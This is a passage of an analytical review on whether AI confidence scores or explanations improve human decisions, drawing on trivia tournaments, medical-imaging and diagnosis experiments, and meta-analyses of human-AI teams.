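Expert trivia players advised by two AI agents rarely cited the agents' confidence scores or explanations. *AI, Take the Wheel* studied two tournaments in which 23 experienced players, in nine teams, worked with 16 agents. Entrants in an open competition had built the agents from language models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each team first agreed on its own answer to a question. It then saw answers from two agents, each with a confidence score and a written explanation, and gave a final answer.

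With the agents' help, teams improved from 42.8% accuracy on their first answers to 81.7% on their final answers. Picking one of the two agents at random would have given 59.4%, and even always knowing which agent to pick would have given only 77.6%.

One of the researchers, an experienced trivia player, watched recordings of the games and noted the reasons teams gave when they revised an answer. The most common reason was that the two agents agreed (54.8%), followed by the team's own knowledge (35.0%). Teams cited an explanation in 4.4% of these decisions and a confidence score in 2.2%.

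When teams chose by confidence score, they were right 52.3% of the time. The agents' scores were not comparable because each agent's builders calculated them differently. In one game, for example, a team had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine. One agent answered carbon with 93% confidence after an arithmetic mistake, and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. A fixed confidence cut-off, like those some of Bansal and colleagues' participants described, would therefore not work across several agents.

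The results are therefore a reason for caution when comparing scores from different models, but they are weak evidence about a single model's score. They also come from very few decisions. An appendix gives slightly different figures for confidence, with teams citing it in 1.6% of 682 decisions and getting 54.5% of those right, or 6 out of 11 (95% confidence interval about 23% to 83%). Teams that cited an explanation were right in 25 out of 30 decisions. A Fisher exact test, which suits small samples, gives p ≈ .10 for the difference.

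Counting the reasons people give aloud probably understates the influence of scores. A player may be swayed by a high score without mentioning it. The count also covers only revised answers, so it misses any team that kept its answer because an agent's score was low. However, the researchers found that scores didn't strongly predict when teams switched answers, which suggests that the scores had limited influence.

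Agreement between the agents had more effect. When both gave the same right answer, teams switched to it 82% of the time, compared with 45% when the agents disagreed and one was right. Teams were right every time they cited agreement, but the analysis excluded questions on which neither the team nor any agent had the right answer. It therefore left out cases where a team swapped one wrong answer for another because two agents agreed on it.

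An agent's agreement could also mislead teams. In 31 cases, one agent repeated the team's wrong answer while the right answer was available from the other. Teams failed to adopt the right answer in 20 of these cases (64.5%).

### Explanations that cite the question

Explanations seemed most useful when they referred to specific clues in the question. In one round, one agent gave the same answer as the players with 95% confidence, and another gave a different answer with 80% confidence. The players read both explanations and preferred the second because it cited the text of the question. They switched to the second agent's answer, which was correct.

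The researchers report a 12% increase in useful switching for such explanations, but it is unclear whether this means 12 percentage points or a relative increase. To see what makes an explanation persuasive, they also measured 57 features of each one and tested how well each feature alone predicted whether the agent was right and whether the players chose its answer.

The best predictors of a right answer were how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question (76% accuracy) and how well it cited specific clues (74%), both as rated by another language model, GPT-4o. The players' choices depended more on superficial features, such as whether the explanation contained quotation marks (70%) or resembled the question in meaning (66%). Citing clues was the only feature among the top predictors of both right answers and players' choices. So people may have followed the better explanations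 partly because good evidence and superficial signs of it often occur together. An agent that quoted the question without understanding it might have been just as persuasive.

The study was observational, so we can't conclude from the 12% that citing clues caused better decisions. The agents wrote their own explanations, and an agent that could cite the right clue was probably also more likely to know the answer. Easier questions may have produced both better explanations and more right answers to switch to. Teams also chose their agents and learned their reputations over several rounds, so they may have had other reasons to trust the agents that wrote good explanations. Because the 1,440 decisions came from only nine teams, a few teams' habits could strongly influence the results.

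A randomised experiment could separate these possibilities by showing different teams the same answer and score, and varying only whether the explanation cited clues. It would need to include wrong answers with equally well-chosen quotations, to test whether people check the evidence or just respond to seeing it.

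## Comparisons in medical decisions

There is little evidence that clinicians are better than crowd workers at spotting a weak explanation or a misplaced confidence score, though they may be, since they know far more about their cases than crowd workers know about beer reviews or strangers' incomes. In most of the medical experiments, adding explanations improved accuracy little, and clinicians still gave up right answers when the AI was wrong. The studies are also poorly suited to comparing scores with explanations. Two of them tested a score and explanations in separate groups, but one recruited lay people and the other medical students.

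### Faces and genetic syndromes

The closest clinical test of adding an explanation to a score involved diagnosing rare diseases that affect the face. Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, asked 31 medical geneticists to decide whether each of 18 photographs showed a child with one of five syndromes or an unaffected child. The geneticists answered first without the AI, then again after seeing its probabilities. Thirteen geneticists, chosen at random, also saw a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the prediction, and a chart of how much the eyes, nose and mouth each contributed.

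The researchers picked the photographs so that the AI was right on 12 and wrong on 6. The table shows how much accuracy changed between the first and second answers.

| | Probabilities (18 people) | Probabilities and saliency map (13 people) |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | +19.0 points | +14.6 points |
| AI wrong | −21.3 points | −20.5 points |
| All photographs | +5.6 points | +3.1 points |

The maps produced no significant benefit, but the experiment could easily have missed one. The 95% confidence interval for the maps' overall effect, calculated from the reported standard deviations, runs from a loss of about 11 points to a gain of about 6.

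Sümer and colleagues suggest that the maps made people more critical of wrong predictions, because participants' confidence fell slightly further with the maps (by 0.15 on a five-point scale) than without them (0.06). But when the AI was wrong, geneticists who saw the maps lost just as much accuracy as those who didn't. Lower confidence might still be useful in a clinic, where an unsure doctor can order a genetic test, whereas the participants had to choose a diagnosis from the photograph.

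The probabilities could mislead too. The AI gave one child with Kabuki syndrome an 89.5% probability of having a different condition. On average, people still rated the probabilities as useful (about 0.6 on a scale from −2 to +2) and the saliency maps as unhelpful (−0.4).

### Meals for people with diabetes

*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) tested confidence scores and explanations in separate groups. Its 108 participants had no medical expertise in diabetes. For each of 20 pairs of photographed meals, they chose the better one for someone with type 2 diabetes, first alone, then with the AI's suggestion, and finally with one of six additional displays, each shown to 18 people. One group read a short written explanation, another saw the foods outlined and labelled, and a third saw confidence scores. The other three groups were asked to rate their own and the AI's confidence, were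 shown questions about the meals, or saw charts of past performance.

The confidence display seems to have helped. Accuracy rose significantly in that group (p = .004), and people became better at following the AI when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong. The results for explanations are unclear because the paper is inconsistent. One passage reports a significant gain for the outlined foods (p = .018), but the abstract and discussion attribute the gain to the written explanation, and the accompanying numbers suggest that the labels were swapped.

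A small p-value in one group and a large one in another don't show that one display worked better than the other, even if the written explanation did help. The paper's breakdown by familiarity with diabetes implies average accuracies of about 74% with confidence scores and 71% with written explanations, a difference of less than one question in 20.

Next to the AI's confidence, the display also showed people an estimate of their own chance of choosing correctly, which GPT-4o produced from their earlier choices. The researchers included the correct answer to the new question in the prompt for this estimate. A low estimate could therefore have hinted that the person's usual way of choosing would fail on this pair. A real tool could not give that hint because it would not have the correct answer.

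Chen, Luo and Sra separate the AI's right and wrong suggestions only for all six groups together. Their counts give these accuracies:

| AI's suggestion | Answers | Right before seeing it | Right after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1,674 | 71.3% | 79.5% |
| Wrong | 486 | 41.8% | 26.3% |

People corrected 42% of their wrong answers when the AI was right and abandoned 46% of their right answers when the AI was wrong, so they were no better than chance at choosing when to switch. Their overall accuracy rose from 64.6% to 67.5%, well below the AI's 77.5%.

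Participants may have had little information to judge by. The researchers determined the correct answers with a formula that ranks a meal higher if its protein and fat fall within set shares of its calories, and compares carbohydrates only if both meals or neither meal qualifies. People can't work that out from a photograph. A written explanation that recommends the meal with fewer carbohydrates sounds sensible but can be wrong under this formula.

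### A heatmap before the diagnosis

In another experiment, participants saw the AI's explanation before its diagnosis. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, recruited 40 qualified radiographers and 54 students, mostly in the United Kingdom and Ireland. Each participant judged whether X-rays from three examinations of the arm or hand showed an abnormality. They looked at each image first by itself, then with a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI. After going through the whole examination, they saw the AI's diagnosis with a percentage confidence. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the study.

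| | No help | Heatmap | Diagnosis and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, AI right | 44.3% | 40.8% | 57.3% |
| Students, AI wrong | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| Radiographers, AI right | 50.5% | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| Radiographers, AI wrong | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% |

When the AI was right, accuracy across both groups rose significantly from the unaided answers to the final ones (p = .007). The heatmap had no overall effect by itself, but it significantly lowered accuracy on examinations with an abnormality, from 65.9% to 57.6%. The experiment is a poor test of explanations because a person can't use a heatmap to check a diagnosis they haven't seen.

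The last column doesn't measure the effect of a confidence score either, because the score always came with the diagnosis and after the heatmap. People also gave their earlier answers one image at a time but gave their final answer for the whole examination, so part of the improvement may have come from seeing every view of the bone.

Unusually, people working unaided did better on the examinations the AI got wrong (62%) than on those it got right (49%). Because their errors overlapped so little with the AI's, a good confidence score could have helped a great deal. But the AI's scores were not good enough, and in one case it missed an abnormality with 99.3% confidence.

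### Medical students and explained advice

A much larger experiment tested confidence scores and explanations both separately and together. Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, gave 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital 15 real clinical cases each. The students stated how probable they thought each diagnosis was, saw advice from GPT-4, and then revised their probabilities. A scoring rule paid them most for reporting what they really believed. GPT-4 was right 73.4% of the time.

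The researchers randomly assigned students to four kinds of advice. GPT-4 gave either a single diagnosis or probabilities for the possible diagnoses, each with or without an explanation. Probabilities show the model's confidence, so this is close to a full factorial design in which confidence scores and explanations are each either shown or left out.

Explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. These figures appear to average over cases where the AI gave only a single diagnosis and cases where it also gave probabilities. A single diagnosis moved students' beliefs more than probabilities did, but explanations made both more persuasive, so showing the model's uncertainty didn't cancel the persuasive effect of an explanation.

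As with crowd workers, explanations made the students more willing to accept wrong answers. Khanna and colleagues estimated how accurate the students thought the AI was from how much they revised their beliefs. With explanations, students treated it as about 88% accurate on cases it got right and 79% accurate on cases it got wrong. Both figures are too high, but the gap between them suggests that students had some sense of which advice was better.

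The paper puts the overall benefit of explanations at 3.2 points, but its own figures imply less:

0.734 × 4.3 − 0.266 × 4.6 ≈ 1.9 points.

The first term alone is 3.2, so the published figure seems to leave out the harm from wrong advice.

Khanna and colleagues also argue that explanations are most dangerous for students who are unsure of the diagnosis. Explained advice lowered these students' accuracy by 14.4 points when the AI was wrong but raised it by 13.8 points when the AI was right. If the AI were right as often for them as for other students, they would gain about 6 points on average, more than anyone else. The argument would hold only if the AI were much less reliable on the cases that students find hard, which is possible but needs separate evidence.

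They propose showing explanations only when the AI's confidence is high, and calculate that this would be worth 25–40% more than always showing them. That figure is a projection from the data. When Bansal and colleagues ran an experiment with explanations adapted to the AI's confidence, people did no better than with the confidence score alone.

### Melanoma

Some of the largest studies are on skin cancer. In 2020, Tschandl and colleagues compared several forms of AI support for recognising it, including probabilities for each diagnosis and a search for similar images with known diagnoses. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) write in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* that the clinicians in that experiment mostly ignored the explanations.

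Chanda and colleagues designed an AI to give explanations that dermatologists would find natural. It looked for features that doctors already use, such as black dots at the edge of a lesion, and diagnosed melanoma if it found at least two. The explanation named the features and outlined them on the image. The study's 116 clinicians judged the same 15 images as melanoma or nevus (a harmless mole) in three phases, at least two weeks apart. They worked without the AI in the first phase, saw its diagnosis in the second, and saw the diagnosis with its explanation in the third.

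| | Alone | AI's diagnosis | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (average for melanomas and nevi) | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement with the AI when it was wrong | | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The AI's diagnosis significantly improved accuracy, but the explanation did not (p = .34). Since there were only two possible diagnoses, the last row means that accuracy fell from 37% to 32% on images the AI misdiagnosed, though this drop could be due to chance (p = .126). The AI was right on about 81% of test images, which implies that accuracy on the images it diagnosed correctly rose from roughly 80% to 82%.

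The explanations in the third phase also conveyed the AI's confidence, describing the evidence for each feature as strong or weak depending on whether the AI's calibrated score for that feature was above 0.7. Clinicians felt 12% more confident in their diagnoses in this phase and trusted the AI 18% more, but the experiment can't show whether these increases came from the features, the outlines or the wording about evidence. Practice may also have contributed, because the third phase always came last.

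The wording probably wasn't the main cause. If clinicians had paid close attention to it, they would have trusted the AI less when it reported only weak evidence, but average trust was 6.95 out of 10 with strong evidence and 6.96 without. Their confidence in their own diagnoses was 0.13 points higher when the evidence was strong, but it had already been 0.07 points higher on the same images in the second phase, before they saw any wording. These results don't test an ordinary confidence score, because the wording described single features and left clinicians to infer how sure the AI was of the diagnosis.

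A follow-up with 76 dermatologists, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, did find a gain, from 79.9% accuracy with the AI's predictions to 82.7% with explanations added (p = .013). The two results are compatible, and a benefit of one or two points would fit both. The first study's averages and p-value give a confidence interval of about −1 to +3 points for the effect of explanations, which just includes the follow-up's estimate of 2.8.

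### Heatmaps for specialists

Neurosurgeons gained little from explanations once they had the AI's prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. They graded 82.5% of scans correctly without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with the prediction and a heatmap. Only the first increase was significant. The heatmap led to an average of one more correct scan for every five surgeons, and 31% of the changes surgeons made after seeing it were mistakes.

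Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies of how clinicians evaluate explanations of medical images. They report that explanations had a positive effect on decisions in 23 of the 34 studies that measured this directly, but that count is probably too high. They cite the neurosurgeons' whole improvement from 82.5% to 88.5% as a positive effect, although most of it came before anyone saw a heatmap. They also describe the geneticists as satisfied with the saliency maps, although the geneticists had rated them as unhelpful.

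Another experiment in the review comes closer to comparing a score with an explanation. Twenty-eight clinicians assessed breast cancer cases with increasingly detailed AI support: first confidence scores, then the tumour's location, then a more detailed display of both. The added detail lowered accuracy compared with the simplest AI display and made the support harder to understand. In a separate mammography experiment, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. Heatmaps, with or without numerical attributes, did not make them less likely to follow wrong suggestions. The researchers had designed these explanations by hand.

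The clearest counterexample comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, in which radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Accuracy, averaged over images with and without lesions, was 79.1% for those who saw only the AI's predictions and 83.8% for those who also saw explanations, a difference of 4.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3).

Both groups detected 90.4% of disease. If that figure is the share of diseased images they caught, the averages imply that radiologists correctly cleared about 68% of healthy images without explanations and 77% with them. The explanations would then have helped by preventing false alarms. This makes sense if they showed where the AI detected a lesion, because a radiologist can check that spot and reject the prediction if nothing is there. A geneticist shown highlighted eyebrows, by contrast, still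 has to work out what they indicate about the diagnosis.

### Lay people and physicians

DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) is a news report on an experiment published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Lay people and primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from images with an AI's prediction alone, a written explanation from a language model, or pictures of similar conditions. The report mentions no confidence score in any of these displays.

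Written explanations swayed lay people whether the AI was right or wrong. When it was right, explanations improved their accuracy by 13.4%, more than the other displays did. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1% with explanations, compared with 14.6% with the prediction alone. Many also became more confident in their wrong answers, even though some of the explanations were deliberately poor. The explanations often referred to features that were hard to make out in the image, and people without training cannot tell whether such features are really there.

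Physicians' accuracy improved by 17.7% with explanations and by 25.8% with the prediction alone, but the difference was not significant, so the explanations may not have affected accuracy. They did bring physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy. DHInsights presents the physicians as much harder to mislead but gives no separate figures for their accuracy when the AI was wrong.

A lay person can still benefit on average if the AI is right often enough. In an experiment in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* (Genc, Ahsen and Zhang, 2025), 4,302 crowd workers classified radiology reports as normal or abnormal, and explanations improved their performance.

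Among people with medical training, those with more experience seem less willing to change their answers. After seeing the AI's diagnosis and confidence, the radiography students reported changing their minds 33% of the time, compared with 19% for qualified radiographers. When the AI was wrong, the students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points and the radiographers' by 4.3, but there were only nine such examinations, so the difference may be due to chance. Keeping one's first answer helps only when the AI is wrong, and correct advice can be useful to doctors. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) found that it helped doctors who were not specialists in the task.

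Experience may also help people make better use of an explanation, but the evidence is less clear. In the first melanoma study, clinicians with more experience of examining skin lesions under magnification tended to gain more from explanations, but the correlation was weak (0.2, p = .03). The clinicians whose accuracy fell most when they saw explanations rarely did such examinations. A named feature such as a grey pattern may help only someone who can recognise it. Yet most of the geneticists had over ten years of experience, and they still lost about 21 points when the AI was wrong, with or without an explanation.

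No experiment here randomly assigned practising clinicians to see either a confidence score or an explanation. Several used an AI that was wrong far more often than a hospital would accept, making errors on a third of the faces and 43% of the X-ray examinations. Errors that frequent may make people more suspicious of the AI than they would be at work, and they also make even a well-built score look overconfident. Ud Din and colleagues found only six studies that explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from the AI's mistakes, and none that measured what happened to patients. In one of the few trials in a working hospital, emergency physicians saw a heatmap along with an AI's reading of chest X-rays for COVID-19 pneumonia and didn't change their diagnoses.

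## What meta-analyses find

Many of the experiments above were too small to detect a modest benefit from either display. A meta-analysis combines many studies to estimate an average effect more precisely. Three meta-analyses and one reanalysis cover confidence scores or explanations, but none pools direct comparisons between the two.

### One scale for different studies

Studies measure performance in different units, such as accuracy, errors or time. Hedges' *g* puts them on one scale by expressing the difference between two groups in standard deviations:

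g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

*M₁* and *M₂* are the group averages, and *s* is the pooled standard deviation, which describes how much people within a group differ from one another:

s = √{[(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²] / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)}

Here *n₁* and *n₂* are the group sizes, and *s₁* and *s₂* are the groups' standard deviations. *J*, which is approximately 1 − 3/(4(n₁ + n₂) − 9), corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. With nine people per group, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment with the bar chart, *J* lowers the estimate by about 5%. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large on this scale too.

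In Bansal and colleagues' experiment with beer reviews, for example, people who saw an explanation of the AI's top answer scored 0.93 percentage points lower than people who saw only its confidence score. The pooled standard deviation was about 5.5 points, so *g* is about −0.17.

A weakness of *g* is that it depends on the spread in accuracy between people, which depends partly on how many cases each person judges. If everyone has a 75% chance of being right on each case, luck alone gives a standard deviation of 11 percentage points with 15 cases and 2 with 500. The same gain in accuracy therefore tends to produce a smaller *g* in an experiment with few cases.

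A meta-analysis averages the effect sizes from different studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Most use a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect varies from study to study and estimates the average effect. A moderator test compares the estimated average effects for studies with and without a particular feature, to see whether they differ by more than chance would explain.

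### Teams against the better partner

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest of these analyses, covers 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, published in 74 papers between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment had to report how well people and the AI each did alone and how well they did together. The table compares the human-AI teams with three baselines.

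| Baseline | Hedges' g for the team | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| AI alone | 0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 |
| Whichever was better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |

People did better with an AI than without one, but on average the team did worse than the better of the two alone. When the task was to make a decision rather than create something, such as a text, the average difference between the team and the better of the two was −0.27. The gain over people alone may be somewhat exaggerated, since tests for publication bias suggested that studies showing such a gain were more likely to be published.

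These averages describe few individual studies well. About 98% of the variation in the last row is more than sampling error can account for.

Much of that variation depended on whether the person or the AI was better alone (F(1,104) = 81.79, p < .001). The team did worse than the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better, and beat the person by 0.46 when the person was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, which used an AI with 73% accuracy on several tasks. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's 73%. On bird photographs, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone.

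Neither confidence scores nor explanations made a significant difference. The subgroup averages are in the supplement to the preprint, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*:

| Shown to people | Effect sizes | Team against the better partner | Team against the person alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 172 | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) | 0.62 (0.51 to 0.73) |
| No explanation | 198 | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) | 0.65 (0.52 to 0.78) |
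| Confidence score | 142 | −0.12 (−0.31 to 0.07) | 0.59 (0.47 to 0.71) |
| No confidence score | 228 | −0.29 (−0.50 to −0.08) | 0.66 (0.52 to 0.81) |

The numbers of effect sizes given here differ from those printed in the supplement, which seems to have put several counts and p-values in the wrong rows. The supplement lists 142 effect sizes with explanations, but Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) count 172 in their reanalysis of the same data, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. The supplement prints 172 under the previous moderator, experimental design. The printed p-values also fit the intervals only if they move down by one moderator. The printed p-value for teams with explanations is .212, which would mean that their loss against the better partner was not statistically significant. The interval implies a p of about .01, and .212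 belongs to teams with confidence scores.

Vaccaro and colleagues report that neither moderator test was significant but give no test statistics. A rough calculation from the subgroup intervals, assuming the subgroups are independent, gives a difference of −0.04 between studies with and without explanations, with an interval from about −0.31 to +0.23. For confidence scores, the difference is +0.17, with an interval from about −0.11 to +0.45. Some experiments contributed to both subgroups, so the true intervals are probably narrower, but the data may still be consistent with a useful benefit from confidence scores. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to both explanations and confidence scores, which is a strong conclusion given how uncertain these estimates are.

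### Why this is not a head-to-head result

The moderator tests mostly compare studies that showed a display with other studies that did not, and those studies also differed in their tasks, models and participants. Researchers chose which display to use, and they may have chosen scores more often for some kinds of task than for others. The slightly better results for scores than for explanations in the table may therefore reflect these differences between studies.

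Suppose that in one study a confidence score raises the team's accuracy from 80% to 85%, and the AI alone is right 90% of the time. In a second study, teams see no score and reach 85% on a task where the better partner alone reaches 80%. Compared with the better partner alone, the teams with the score are five points worse and the teams without it are five points better. Comparing the two studies this way makes the score look harmful, even though it raised accuracy in the first study.

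A comparison within one experiment avoids this problem. If researchers randomly assign people to see a score or not, both groups face the same cases and the same AI. They therefore have the same baseline, and subtracting one group's result from the other's removes it.

Differences between studies seem to have affected the results for confidence scores. Teams with a score came closer to the better partner's performance than teams without one, but they gained slightly less over people working alone. A score that helped people decide should have improved both figures. This pattern would appear if people were more often the stronger partner in the studies that showed scores, because teams in such studies tend to do better against the better partner and gain less over the person. A difference of about 20 percentage points in the share of studies where people were stronger would be enough to produce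 both results, even if the scores had no effect. Chance could also have produced them.

The analysis also tests each moderator separately. Many studies showed both confidence scores and explanations, as did all of Bansal and colleagues' explanation conditions, so the two groups of studies overlap. A head-to-head estimate would require experiments that randomly assigned people to one display or the other, and there are few of those to pool.

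### Explanations against the prediction alone

Two other meta-analyses covered experiments in which one group saw an AI's prediction and another also saw an explanation. They averaged, across experiments, the difference between the two groups.

The first, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), found no significant benefit from explanations. It included 11 such comparisons with 999 observations in total, and the average effect was 0.07 (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.30). The prediction interval, which estimates where the true effect of a new study would fall, ran from −0.59 to 0.74, so adding an explanation to a new tool could produce anything from a clear loss to a clear gain.

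This analysis doesn't measure the effect of explanations alone, because Schemmer and colleagues counted confidence scores as a form of explainable AI. Up to two of the 11 comparisons tested a confidence score, one from Zhang and colleagues' income task and one from a study of dog breeds. None of the 11 came from Bansal and colleagues' experiments, because every group with an AI saw its confidence. Schemmer and colleagues instead counted the groups that saw confidence but no explanation as "explained" in a separate comparison with people working without AI.

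A much larger meta-analysis by Felix Haag of the University of Bamberg, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), compared explanations with predictions alone across 68 pairs of conditions and 7,706 participants. Explanations had an average effect of 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16; p = .02). If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, this is about one more right answer per 100 cases. The result is consistent with the earlier one, whose interval easily includes 0.09.

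By contrast, people who saw an AI's prediction with an explanation outperformed people with no help by 0.52. Most of that benefit thus seems to come from the prediction. In an earlier conference version, *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (2025), Haag concluded that explanations were not the decisive reason for the improvement.

Haag also rated each study's risk of bias with RoB 2, a standard tool for randomised trials. Common concerns were that a study didn't describe how it had assigned people to groups, excluded people after assigning them, or had no analysis plan made in advance. Zhang and colleagues' decision to recruit the chart group separately is an example of the kind of problem the tool looks for. The added benefit of explanations was larger in the studies with more of these problems:

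| Risk of bias | Effect of adding an explanation | p |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | .38 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | .02 |
| High | 0.28 | < .01 |

The three averages differed significantly (p = .02). Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07, and its interval (−0.01 to 0.15) included zero. For the low-risk studies alone, the p-value implies an interval from about −0.06 to 0.16, so the most reliable evidence is consistent with little or no benefit and rules out a large one. Haag was fairly lenient in calling a study low-risk, since a study could qualify if its only problem was a missing analysis plan.

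The significance of the overall effect is fragile for another reason. The 68 comparisons come from at most 33 studies, and comparisons from the same study share a task and a model. Haag adjusted for shared control groups but otherwise treated the comparisons as independent. A statistical model that groups effect sizes by experiment, like the one Vaccaro and colleagues used, might have given Haag a wider interval, and the lower end of his was only 0.01.

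However, his selection rules left out some of the evidence most favourable to explanations. He excluded experiments in which the same people used several displays, because what people learn from one display may affect how they use the next. This rule excludes Tatasciore and colleagues' vehicle task and the melanoma studies.

Haag found no significant difference between explanations based on attributes, similar cases and counterfactuals. He didn't test whether explanations help less when the screen already shows a confidence score.

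### When people learn the right answers

Berger and colleagues argue that the disappointing averages partly reflect how researchers run these experiments. In a typical study in the Vaccaro data, people judged about 30 cases in one session and never found out which answers were right, so they had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. Only 10 of the 74 studies included conditions that gave people feedback on the correct answers during the main task, and those conditions supplied 98 of the 370 effect sizes.

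Berger and colleagues posted their reanalysis as a preprint, *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, in December 2025 and published a revised version in September 2026. The main estimates stayed the same, but the conclusions became more cautious. In the preprint's abstract, they concluded that explanations are useful only when people can learn from feedback to verify the AI's reliability. In the published article, they changed "only" to "mainly", described the results as correlational and called for experiments.

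The table compares teams with the better partner. The ranges are 95% credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals. The second row comes from the preprint's supplement.

| | Feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |
| No explanation | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) |

Among conditions with explanations, team results were better by 0.60 (0 to 0.94) in those with feedback. The Bayes factor was 21, so the data were 21 times as likely under models in which feedback mattered as under models in which it didn't. Without explanations, the Bayes factor was 0.59, which is too close to 1 to be strong evidence either way. Berger and colleagues analysed the two groups separately, and strong evidence in one group with weak evidence in the other doesn't establish that feedback matters more when people see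 explanations.

The idea is plausible, because someone who sees the AI's reasons and then the right answer can learn which reasons tend to go with mistakes. But none of the 74 studies varied whether people received feedback, so this is again a comparison across studies. Only 24 effect sizes had both feedback and explanations, and the preprint lists just five publications that could have supplied them.

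Two of the five studies fit poorly with the claim that feedback makes explanations useful. One is by Bansal and colleagues, and its 11 explanation displays may account for nearly half of the 24 effect sizes. Teams given explanations in that study did better than either the people or the AI alone, but so did teams given only the confidence score and the same feedback. The people and the AI were also similarly accurate, which makes it easier for a team to beat both. The other study is by Alufaisan and colleagues. It had the most negative effect in Schemmer and colleagues' comparison of explanations with predictions alone.

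Berger and colleagues checked for other differences between the studies by adding each of Vaccaro and colleagues' moderators to the analysis in turn, and the direction of the results didn't change. These checks can't fully account for the matched accuracy in Bansal and colleagues' study, because the relevant moderator records only who was better, not by how much. The supplement's list of feedback studies also mistakenly names 11 publications instead of 10, and its effect sizes add up to 137 instead of 98.

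Feedback may also be harder to provide at work than in an experiment. Almost all the feedback in these studies came immediately after each case, but a lender may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays. Berger and colleagues warn that people learn poorly from delayed or unreliable feedback.

The reanalysis doesn't test confidence scores in the same way. Berger and colleagues report no separate results for feedback with and without a score, although they suggest that people could learn to use confidence as a cue. Feedback might well help them learn, since people who see the right answers can find out how often a prediction marked 90% is right. To compare how feedback affects people's use of scores and explanations, researchers would need to randomly assign people to a score or an explanation, and to feedback or none.

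## Task features that decide which display helps

The meta-analyses found little average benefit from either display, but results varied widely between studies. Simple arithmetic shows why the same display can help on one task and hurt on another.

### When a confidence score helps

Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions. It has high confidence on 60 of them and gets 95% of those right. It has low confidence on the other 40 and gets 60% of those right. Without human help, it answers 57 + 24 = 81 questions correctly.

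Now suppose a person follows the AI on the high-confidence questions and decides alone on the low-confidence ones. If the person gets 75% of the low-confidence questions right, the total rises to 57 + 30 = 87. At 55%, the total falls to 57 + 22 = 79, and following the AI on everything would have been better. The confidence score is equally good in both cases, and the person uses it the same way, but it raises the total only if the person can get more than 60% of the low-confidence questions right.

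A person's overall accuracy doesn't settle this. Ana and Ben, two invented people, each get 75 of the 100 questions right without help:

| | High-confidence questions right alone (of 60) | Low-confidence questions right alone (of 40) | Total right alone | Total right when using the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 45 | 30 | 75 | 87 |
| Ben | 53 | 22 | 75 | 79 |

Both are less accurate than the AI overall, yet Ana improves on it. Relative skill still matters, because someone who is generally better than the AI is more likely to be better on the questions where its confidence is low. This fits the pooled finding that when the person is better than the AI, the two together tend to do better than either alone.

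### Error overlap

Ben gains nothing from the score because he tends to fail on the same questions as the AI. To measure this, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) defines the opportunity as the number of cases where the AI is wrong and the person is right, and the risk as the number where the AI is right and the person is wrong. Replacing the AI's answers with the person's changes the number of right answers by the opportunity minus the risk.

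If Ana's and Ben's errors on the 40 low-confidence questions are unrelated to the AI's, Ana's opportunity there is 12 questions and her risk is 6, so she gains 6; Ben's opportunity is 8.8 and his risk is 10.8, so he loses 2.

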